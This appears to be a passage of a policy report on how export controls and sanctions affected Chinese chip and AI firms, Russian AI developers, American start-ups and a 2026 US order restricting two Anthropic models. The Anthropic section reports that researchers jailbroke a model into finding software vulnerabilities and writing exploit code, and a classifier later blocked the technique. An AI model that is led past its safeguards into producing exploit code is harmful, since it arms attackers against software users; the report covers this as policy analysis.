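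A federal judge cleared Jinhua of the charges in February 2024, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). That November, DIGITIMES's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* listed Jinhua among Chinese companies expanding production of an older type of memory, and described it as having "recently emerged from US sanctions". The phrase may refer to the acquittal, which did not by itself take Jinhua off the Entity List. The project seems to have been delayed by about six years rather than ended.

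CXMT, another Chinese DRAM company dating from 2016, offers a rough comparison for those six years. Washington did not list it in 2018. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* reports that its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 32 billion yuan, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But CXMT did not face Micron's lawsuit or the criminal charges, as Jinhua did. It also lost 6 billion yuan in those nine months, so an unrestricted Jinhua would probably still have needed a patient sponsor.

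Two American restrictions on ZTE, which makes network equipment and phones, had opposite results. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2016 over sales to Iran, but repeatedly extended a temporary licence while ZTE cooperated with investigators, as Akin Gump's *Denial of Export Privileges for ZTE* explains. The company kept operating. In a March 2017 settlement, ZTE accepted a seven-year ban that the department would suspend as long as ZTE complied and answered its questions truthfully. The department later concluded that ZTE had misled it about disciplining the staff responsible.

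The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018, and it was due to last until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). BNN Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE ceases major operations after U.S. trade ban* reports that ZTE could no longer buy semiconductors from Qualcomm or optical components from Lumentum. Within four weeks, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased, although it still had sufficient cash, according to *ZTE announces its major operating activities have ceased* (2018). The cash did not help because ZTE could not sell phones without their main chips.

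In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and the department lifted the ban in July. Because the same company had kept operating under a restriction with temporary licences and stopped under one without them, this is stronger evidence that the cutoff caused the stoppage than a comparison between two firms would be.

An AI laboratory that rents its chips is closer to ZTE's position than one that owns them, because its provider can cut it off.

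### Why 01.AI stopped building larger models

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to compete at the frontier. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export ban, obtained more H100s through its investor Alibaba and added some H800s. In May 2024 it released Yi-Large and was planning a bigger model, Yi-X-Large. Lee later told the Chinese outlet LatePost that he dropped the bigger model within weeks (republished by Wallstreetcn as *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*, 2025).

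TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr that 01.AI laid off its entire infrastructure and pre-training teams in December 2024 and that Alibaba had made them offers. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Lee denied selling the teams and said they had joined a joint laboratory with Alibaba. He told 36Kr that 01.AI would still train models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. The Decoder reported that by March 2025 the company planned to concentrate on adapting DeepSeek's models for corporate clients, so 01.AI counts as having changed direction, in the terms used for the Chinese laboratories.

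Lee gave LatePost three main reasons: only large companies could afford to keep developing the biggest models, extra computing power was bringing smaller gains, and start-ups had to show revenue sooner than he had expected. He mentioned chip limits later in the interview, in the same sentence as the smaller sums that Chinese start-ups can raise.

Judging by Lee's own figures, money seems to have been a larger problem for 01.AI than the export controls. He put the cost of 5,000 to 10,000 chips at $200 million to $300 million a year, up to 21 times the company's 2024 revenue of a little over $14 million. Even if the controls had doubled the price of computing power in China, the chips without controls would still have cost at least 7 times that revenue. Lee expected revenue to grow several times over in 2025, but even four times the 2024 figure would not have covered this lower cost.

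The argument about diminishing returns is less convincing for a company of this size. Lee said that going from one chip to ten gives the value of 9.5 chips, while going from 100,000 to a million gives the value of only 300,000. By those figures, the waste becomes serious in clusters at least ten times as large as the ones whose cost worried him. In the same week, he told 36Kr that the decision did not come from doubts about whether larger models keep improving.

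Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, was also inconsistent about chips. In October 2024, months after dropping Yi-X-Large, he said that "financing and chips will not be a problem" for China's six leading model start-ups if they had enough talent and determination (TMTPost, 2024). Three months later he described both as handicaps. He made the first remark while discussing a new model's high ranking and the second while explaining a retreat, so neither is good evidence of how scarce chips were. He also said in January 2025 that 01.AI owned no GPUs and trained on rented ones, which leaves it unclear what happened to its stockpile.

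The controls might have worked by discouraging investors from funding laboratories that may not be able to get chips. This effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage of money. But ByteDance faced the same chip rules and reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on large models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups combined had raised. A start-up competing with ByteDance would have struggled to raise enough money even if chips had been plentiful.

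Lee also told 36Kr that very large models were strategically important to China, particularly because of foreign technology restrictions. This is the rise in strategic value (R) that might keep a restricted project going. However, strategic value could help 01.AI pay for chips only if the state or a larger company funded the work because of it. In a sense, Alibaba did this by taking over the researchers and the work, so the frontier training continued under another employer.

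### Baichuan and the other start-ups

The Chinese startup Baichuan announced in April 2025 that it would refocus on medicine. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presents the decision as an attempt to survive after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model transformed the market. Baichuan could evidently still get some computing power, because it trained its M1 series of medical models from scratch on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That doesn't prove it had enough to train a frontier model, which needs far more computing power for the same amount of text.

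The first cutbacks came before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, so its success cannot explain them. In October 2024, KrASIA's *Two of China’s AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth* relayed a report that two of six leading Chinese start-ups (Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot and Stepfun) had reduced their pre-training teams. The report did not name the two. 01.AI had already given up its larger model by then. DeepSeek's free models later removed much of the reason to resume pre-training. Lee concluded in March 2025 that training one's own model was worthwhile only with hundreds of millions of users, and he thought Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could justify it but 01.AI could not.

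At least three of the other four companies were still training large models in 2026. One of them, Zhipu, had been on the Entity List since January 2025. It faced the heaviest American restrictions of any of the start-ups, yet it continued after two that the US government had not singled out gave up. The selection effect could explain this too, if officials listed the company they thought least likely to quit. Even so, Zhipu's survival fits poorly with the idea that restrictions decided which of the six gave up.

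### American start-ups that gave up too

Inflection, founded in 2022, was free to buy Nvidia's best chips, and in 2023 it announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed its technology and hired almost all of its staff, including two of its three founders. What was left of Inflection turned to business customers. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision on the deal, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), records a submission that Inflection had struggled to keep its chatbot, Pi, competitive with the leading models. It also mentions the financial resources the team would have at Microsoft. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by web visits from the United Kingdom.

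Adept, which built software agents on its own models, followed in June 2024, when Amazon hired its chief executive and most of its staff. The company said that continuing its plan would have meant spending "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Investors had already put in $414 million (Albergotti, 2024, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*). Adept had also explored a sale to several companies, including Meta, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. The founders of a third American company, Character.AI, left for Google that August.

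The exits of Inflection and Adept look very similar to 01.AI's. In each case, a large technology company hired the researchers without buying the start-up, and the remaining business sold products instead of developing frontier models. Inflection and Adept faced no chip controls, so a start-up can end up this way without being restricted.

There are too few cases to tell whether Chinese start-ups gave up more often than American ones. Two of the six Chinese companies did, but there is no agreed list of American start-ups to compare them with, and adding or dropping a single name would change the American rate a lot. If the American list also had six companies, the difference between the two countries would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level whether none, some or all of the American companies had given up (by Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples).

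Timing also doesn't show whether the restrictions stopped these projects. Inflection exited first, about two months before Lee dropped 01.AI's Yi-X-Large. 01.AI gave up soonest after its founding, at about a year, while Inflection and Baichuan each lasted two years. But Inflection started before ChatGPT, when there were fewer rivals and a start-up could go longer without customers.

Lee expected a similar shake-out in China and the United States, with three Chinese developers and perhaps four American ones coming to dominate (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). He left Moonshot and Zhipu off the Chinese list, but both were still competing in late 2026.

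### Reports of delays since 2025

By early December 2026, no Chinese frontier laboratory was known to have closed, merged or cancelled a training run because of the controls, though many delays were reported. DeepSeek's planned R2 model was on hold in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed*, which cites a shortage of Nvidia chips and the chief executive's dissatisfaction with the model. That August, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) linked a delay to a failed attempt, encouraged by Chinese officials, to train on Huawei's chips. The company's next major release was V4. If DeepSeek dropped R2, the work on it probably went into later models.

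Zhipu and Moonshot are the latest cases. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The article's sources partly blame better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Those safeguards come from OpenAI and Anthropic and are not export controls. The remote-access rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The restricted laboratory in the worked example similarly chooses a smaller project.

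Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The same report says that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the large training runs behind new models. If K4 is late, both measures may be responsible.

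Outsiders know about the end of Yi-X-Large only because Lee talked about it, and other laboratories may have dropped models for lack of chips without saying so.

### When a restriction ends a commercial project

Jinhua and ZTE stopped because they suddenly lost supplies they constantly needed, had too little in stock and could not quickly find another supplier. When one of these conditions was absent, companies usually kept going. ZTE had temporary licences in 2016, Huawei could turn to SMIC, and DeepSeek already had H800s when the rules tightened. Money cannot replace a missing part, as ZTE found, but it lets a company wait for a settlement.

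Renting chips abroad has been an important substitute for Chinese AI laboratories, and the November rule restricts it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through partners abroad, and that practitioners considered Huawei's chips about two generations behind.

A restriction that only raises costs ends projects that were already close to breaking even. In the worked example, the restriction turned a surplus of 10 into a loss of 6, but a project with a surplus of 20 would still have had 4 left. The founder of the weaker project would probably say, correctly, that the money had run out, even though the project might have continued without the restriction. Controls could therefore have helped stop some projects at start-ups like 01.AI without being named as the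 cause, although the American exits suggest that many such companies would have failed anyway.

A laboratory that is struggling to train frontier models can also switch to building applications. The founder of a Chinese education-technology company told the news agency AFP that the new rules had hardly affected firms that build applications, because few of them train their own models (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). The controls make frontier training harder but leave the application business nearly as attractive as before. Good open-weight models make switching even easier.

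Moonshot comes closest to meeting the conditions that stopped ZTE. It has no comparable stock of its own chips, and a person familiar with its operations said that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss of overseas access. It is looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the limit of 12 million TPP applies to data centres there too. However, it has until 17 February 2027 to adapt, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will review requests to continue existing services case by case. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and it has a popular model to sell in the meantime. It is therefore more likely to slow down than to close, at least in 2027. If its investors decide that a model every twelve months is too slow to keep up, Moonshot could face the same choice Lee did in 2024.

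## What have sanctions done to AI development in Russia?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russian banks, investment and trade, and restricted chip exports to the country. Russia also had a much smaller technology industry than China, with no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC. If restrictions could end a country's large AI projects, we would expect to see that in Russia.

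Yet the two main Russian developers, the state-controlled bank Sber (also known as Sberbank) and the technology group Yandex, still develop AI models. Sber released a new version of its GigaChat model in November 2026. Neither company is near the frontier. Sber says it trains its models from scratch, while Yandex reportedly built its latest family on weights published by another developer. Sanctions made chips scarce and expensive for both companies, but Russian AI was already short of money, staff and foreign customers before 2022.

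### Chips, services and people

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. In 2024, Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). That figure leaves out some chips that arrived through third countries. LB.ua's *38 зі 106 російських ШІ-компаній дотичних до війни не перебувають під санкціями* (2026) reports a finding by the analytical group Kontur that sanctioned microelectronics cost Russian buyers about twice as much as before the invasion. If the 84 per cent is a fall in value and AI chips also doubled in price, the number of chips in the import records fell by about 92 per cent.

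Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new Russian customers in March 2022, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 covers Russian companies as well as Chinese ones. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares within days of the invasion, and the United States blocked Sber's assets that April. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country that year and not returned.

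### Baikal Electronics without TSMC

Baikal Electronics designs processors for computers and servers. Before the war, TSMC made almost all of them in Taiwan (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). TSMC and the companies that packaged the chips then stopped working with Baikal and refused to hand over about 300,000 finished processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of Russian-made chips are defective*. The sanctions also stopped Baikal from getting new licences for the designs its processors rely on, which come from the British company Arm (TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate* gives the background).

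Baikal's best server chip, the Baikal-S, had only reached the sample stage. The company had planned to make 600,000 a year by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite restrictions, Russia allegedly finds new way to produce sanctioned 48-core Baikal-S*. In November 2024 the Russian press reported that 1,000 had arrived, and Exovera (2025) notes that nobody declared where they came from. Baikal may have found another foundry, probably in China, or ordered from TSMC through a front company.

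Baikal also tried to have chips packaged in Russia, which means mounting finished silicon in a case with electrical connections. This is much easier than making the silicon, but more than half of the batches were defective. A source told the newspaper Vedomosti that the equipment was badly adjusted and the staff lacked the skills.

Huawei also lost access to TSMC, but it could turn to China's SMIC. Russia's most advanced chipmaking programme aims for 65-nanometre technology by 2030, roughly 25 years behind the leading edge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Baikal has persisted in the sense used here, but only on a tiny scale and with help from a foreign factory.

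Baikal would not have replaced Nvidia even if it had thrived, because it makes general-purpose processors. Reports in 2023 suggested that it was preparing an AI chip. A Russian commentator expected the chip to take three years, cost 2 billion roubles (about $22 million at the time) and still need a foreign manufacturer. In October 2026, a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in the trusted systems that run critical infrastructure. The headline of CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) attributes this to a lack of Russian graphics processors.

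### GigaChat and the chips behind it

Sber launched GigaChat in April 2023, more than a year after the invasion, so the sanctions did not deter it from starting. In November 2025 it published a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. A SourceForge software listing, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, says the model was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The listing is a weak source, but the result is plausible because DeepSeek's V3, released eleven months earlier, had almost the same number of active parameters and slightly more training data. Sber may have trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch, but the model uses an attention method that DeepSeek introduced.

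That is 10 to 15 per cent of the computing that went into Moonshot's Kimi K3, calculated on the same basis as the estimates for Chinese models. The training run would still have been large for Russia's pre-war hardware. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would have occupied about 3,100 Nvidia A100s for 90 days. The A100 was the best Nvidia chip for AI training that Russian companies could buy before the war. Yandex used 800 of them for 65 days to train an earlier model, according to immers.cloud, a company that rents out chips.

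Bryanski reports in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* that the supercomputers Russia uses to train AI date from before the war, but they can't be the only machines it uses. Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, released in July 2026, says the company trained the model entirely in "native FP8", an 8-bit number format. Nvidia's first data-centre chip with circuits for FP8, the H100, went on sale in autumn 2022, after the war began. Sber therefore probably used newer Nvidia chips that had reached Russia despite the controls, rented some abroad, or used Chinese chips that support FP8.

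The first explanation fits other evidence. Бикбов (2026) writes in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* that large Russian models run on American chips bought through "parallel import", meaning without the manufacturer's consent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian company that advertises a "sovereign" server design but buys its AI chips on the grey market.

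Russian companies have had difficulty obtaining Chinese chips, despite the two countries' friendship. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) reports that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said during a visit to Beijing in May 2026 that he hoped to use them for GigaChat. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Huawei was already struggling to meet Chinese demand. The Russian bank VTB put a cluster of Chinese graphics processors into trial operation, but its deputy head complained that such technology was difficult to find, test and import on an industrial scale, according to 24 Канал's *Даже чипы заменили на китайские*.

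Kazakhstan is another possible source. Its president told Vladimir Putin in November 2026 that Sber and Yandex were welcome there. The month before, the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, or up to 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Unless the supplier obtains a licence, the remote-access rule limits a data centre's embargoed tenants to the combined equivalent of about 42 servers with the weaker B200 chips. Freedom's head also cut his business ties with Russia in 2022, so he may not want Russian tenants.

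### Scores that mostly come from Sber

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters, down from 702 billion in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. Sber (2026) said in July that it had built a strong model with "fundamentally fewer resources" and come close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures. A chip shortage is one reason to build a smaller flagship model, but a smaller model also costs less to run, and Sber had switched to a more efficient architecture. The reduction alone therefore doesn't show that the project was shrinking.

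Sber unveiled GigaChat 4 on 26 November. It can use software tools over more than a hundred steps, though Sber (2026) acknowledges that leading foreign models could already work this way. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports Sber's comparison with four Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral. GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian conversation, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 87 on general tasks. Sber left out Kimi K3 and every closed American model.

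Sber said in 2025 that GigaChat 3 Ultra led the Russian-language benchmark MERA, ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, according to CNews' *«Сбер» выложил в открытый доступ линейку передовых российских нейросетевых моделей* (2025). This earlier claim has a similar weakness, because MERA is a project of Russia's AI Alliance, and a senior Sber executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs the alliance's supervisory board.

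There is little independent evidence about individual models. Stanford's 2024 ranking placed Russia 28th of 36 countries, but it covers research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy, and doesn't test particular models. Sber has published GigaChat 4's weights, so outsiders can check its scores. Yandex's claims are harder to check because its models are proprietary. *Yandex challenges GPT* (www1.ru, 2026) reports the company's claim that its Alice AI LLM Flash beat GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on 56 per cent of business tasks, which is a narrow margin.

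### Building on other developers' weights

In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model that it had trained itself and one of the largest any company had published. Four generations of YandexGPT followed between May 2023 and October 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*. For Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025, Yandex started from open-source weights and then did extensive further training, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a third-party catalogue that does not name the weights. Antipov's (2026) report on Russia's new AI law, *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, supports this account, citing unnamed sources who placed Sber's model in the law's "sovereign" category and Yandex's in the "national" one, which allows foreign components.

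The online bank T-Bank has relied more on adapting existing models. It built *T-pro-it-1.0* on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a first stage of extra training on 100 billion tokens, mostly in Russian. Yandex used 150 times as much text to train the small, 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite (Featherless, *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain*, 2025). *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the paper on T-Bank's next version, describes the two main approaches in Russia as training on mainly Russian text and adapting multilingual models. It says that early versions of GigaChat and YandexGPT lagged behind leading multilingual models such as Qwen.

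T-Bank's approach is clearly adaptation. Yandex is a harder case, because it did a lot of its own training on top of the borrowed weights. Outsiders could easily miss this kind of change, because the company kept releasing models under its own name. Its budget might not have fallen, since serving millions of users is expensive regardless of who did the first stage of training. A project can therefore keep its name, staff and funding while giving up the most demanding part of its original aim.

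Russian customers also use Chinese models directly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that clients of the cloud provider MTS used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. On Yandex's platform, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models together accounted for 42 per cent of the tokens. Competition from these models lowers the commercial value (V) of training a model from scratch in Russia.

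The state offers some compensation. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that, under the law that took effect on 1 September 2026, developers of sovereign and national models qualify for support and potentially for protected markets. The government has yet to decide the details of the support. An early draft would have required both kinds of model to use only Russian training data and only Russian citizens as developers. The government dropped this requirement after large companies objected that all Russian developers relied on foreign components, so it would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent and double the time needed to bring products to market.

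Officials must also be satisfied that both kinds of model respect Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A government that mainly wants to control the information its citizens get from a model can achieve most of that by adapting a Chinese one. World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* likewise argues that hardware shortages led the Kremlin to shift its focus from building the most advanced systems to influencing information. The half-size project in the worked example kept most of its strategic value (R) for a similar reason.

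### Sanctions, war and older weaknesses

Many of the problems with AI development in Russia are older than the sanctions. According to *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025), a 2021 study for the Russian government found too few specialists, little venture capital, weak sales abroad and dependence on imports. In 2023, Russia spent 0.94 per cent of its economic output on research and development, while China spent 2.6 per cent of an economy almost nine times as large, or about 24 times as much in total. Russian companies would have struggled to match Chinese training runs even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

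Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and courts, and argues that countries ruled by a small circle of people are destined for technological stagnation. China is a counterexample, since power there is hardly less concentrated and its AI laboratories are second only to America's. Kiselev's comparison of companies is more useful. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company with a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Moving abroad freed the business from both sanctions and Russian regulation, and Kiselev says that either would have ruled out such a deal for a company in Russia. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sanctions from that of regulation.

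The war has also harmed Russian AI development in ways unrelated to sanctions. Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, and Putin then signed a decree letting companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. Many specialists would have left to avoid conscription or repression even without sanctions. Those who stayed have more military work to do. LB.ua reports that 34 companies are developing military AI, mostly by adapting existing technology for tasks such as target recognition in drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that unmanned systems and AI are now priorities at every level of Russian policy. This military demand can keep engineers and money in AI without leading to better language models.

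Some of the isolation was deliberate. Russia created a register of domestic software in 2015 and generally barred government bodies from buying foreign software when the register listed a suitable Russian alternative, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Atlantic Council (2024) concludes that technological isolation had become a goal for Moscow as well as a result of sanctions, emigration and the departure of foreign firms.

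Sanctions had their clearest effect on hardware, leading directly to TSMC's withdrawal, fewer chip imports and higher prices. It is much harder to tell whether they caused the move to using other developers' open weights. 01.AI made a similar move in China, mainly because it lacked money. Sanctions made it more expensive for Yandex to do all its own training, but even with every chip it wanted, Yandex could still have downloaded good open weights for free in 2025.

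## Did withholding American models lead other countries to start their own projects?

Russian companies lost access to American chips but could still download open-weight models from elsewhere. In June 2026 the United States withheld finished models from allies as well as rivals. For eighteen days, a government order required the American laboratory Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted new safety conditions and continued its work. Allied governments asked for access and talked of independence, but the main European AI programmes that moved forward in the following months had begun before the order.

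### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the administration, and the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

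The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Foreign customers therefore lost a three-day-old product but could go back to its predecessor.

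On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially came back only for selected American organisations, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports. Sending it abroad no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its international partners, so foreign organisations could remain without the stronger cybersecurity tool.

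### A letter to one company

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect at once, without a published rule or a comment period. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. This second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that covered every foreigner.

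The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies similar reasoning to Fable, whose users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code. The department could reply that access does give away the technology, because distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. The essay gives a reason to doubt this argument. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from a program to its source code.

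An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later, which left its authority unsettled. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that one-off actions like this can add up to a rule that nobody could debate beforehand.

### Why the government acted

The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed nothing special, because in its own tests every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, although it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong before and after the fix.

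Other accounts involve China. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised this with it. Tech Policy Press attributes the order at least partly to a suspicion that Chinese users could use American models to attack American infrastructure. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* emphasises distillation instead.

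The order may also have had a political motive, because Anthropic had tried to place ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* suggests that the order may have been "strong-arming" by an administration that disliked the company.

The way the order ended fits the security explanations reasonably well. Organisations the government trusted got Mythos 5 back first, and the public got Fable 5 back once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique. At about the same time, the government also asked another developer to limit a new release to trusted partners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so a grudge against Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, though it could still have made officials quicker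 to act.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It says the classifier succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. The company also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release
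- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a voluntary industry standard for security and testing

None of these terms limits the size or number of models that Anthropic may train. The promise of early access makes sense only if both sides expected Anthropic to keep building more capable models. Anthropic therefore continued developing models, with more government involvement in its releases and a somewhat less convenient product.

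That is unsurprising, because the order restricted Anthropic's sales but not its chips. In the continuation rule, it reduced commercial value (V) for less than three weeks. A longer order could have reduced the company's chance of success (p) by keeping foreign employees away from the models they were developing. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The order would have affected a smaller share, because it did not apply to citizens or lawful residents.

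### Which plans came after the order?

Allied leaders first asked to regain access, which was far easier than building a substitute. President Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June on supplying advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National (2026) quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Fable 5 was available again within two weeks.

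Four days after the order, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described a rush for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. That was too soon for new budgets or chip orders. The table separates what governments and companies had already started from what came later. The dates for EUROPA come from Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, the dates for the data centres from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the dates for Britain from Woodward and Rogoyski.

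| Project | Before 12 June 2026 | After 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA, an open EU model with more than 400 billion parameters | The European Commission opened the contest in February 2026 | The Commission chose the winner on 19 June |
| Up to seven large EU data centres ("AI gigafactories") | The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 | Bids were due by 12 November |
| British open-weight national model | A consortium was already building it | Release planned for late 2026 |

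The Commission had already spent months running the EUROPA contest when the announcement came, a week after the order, so the contest did not begin as a response to the order. The winner, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, gets up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*.

The data-centre programme is much larger, with up to €10 billion of public money. It now has seven planned sites, up from four or five in earlier plans, but this may not mean more computing power. The earlier plan was for about 100,000 advanced processors per site, whereas bidders for four of the seven only have to start with as many as Europe's most powerful existing AI facility has. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction should start later that year, and the centres should open within 18 months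 of that start.

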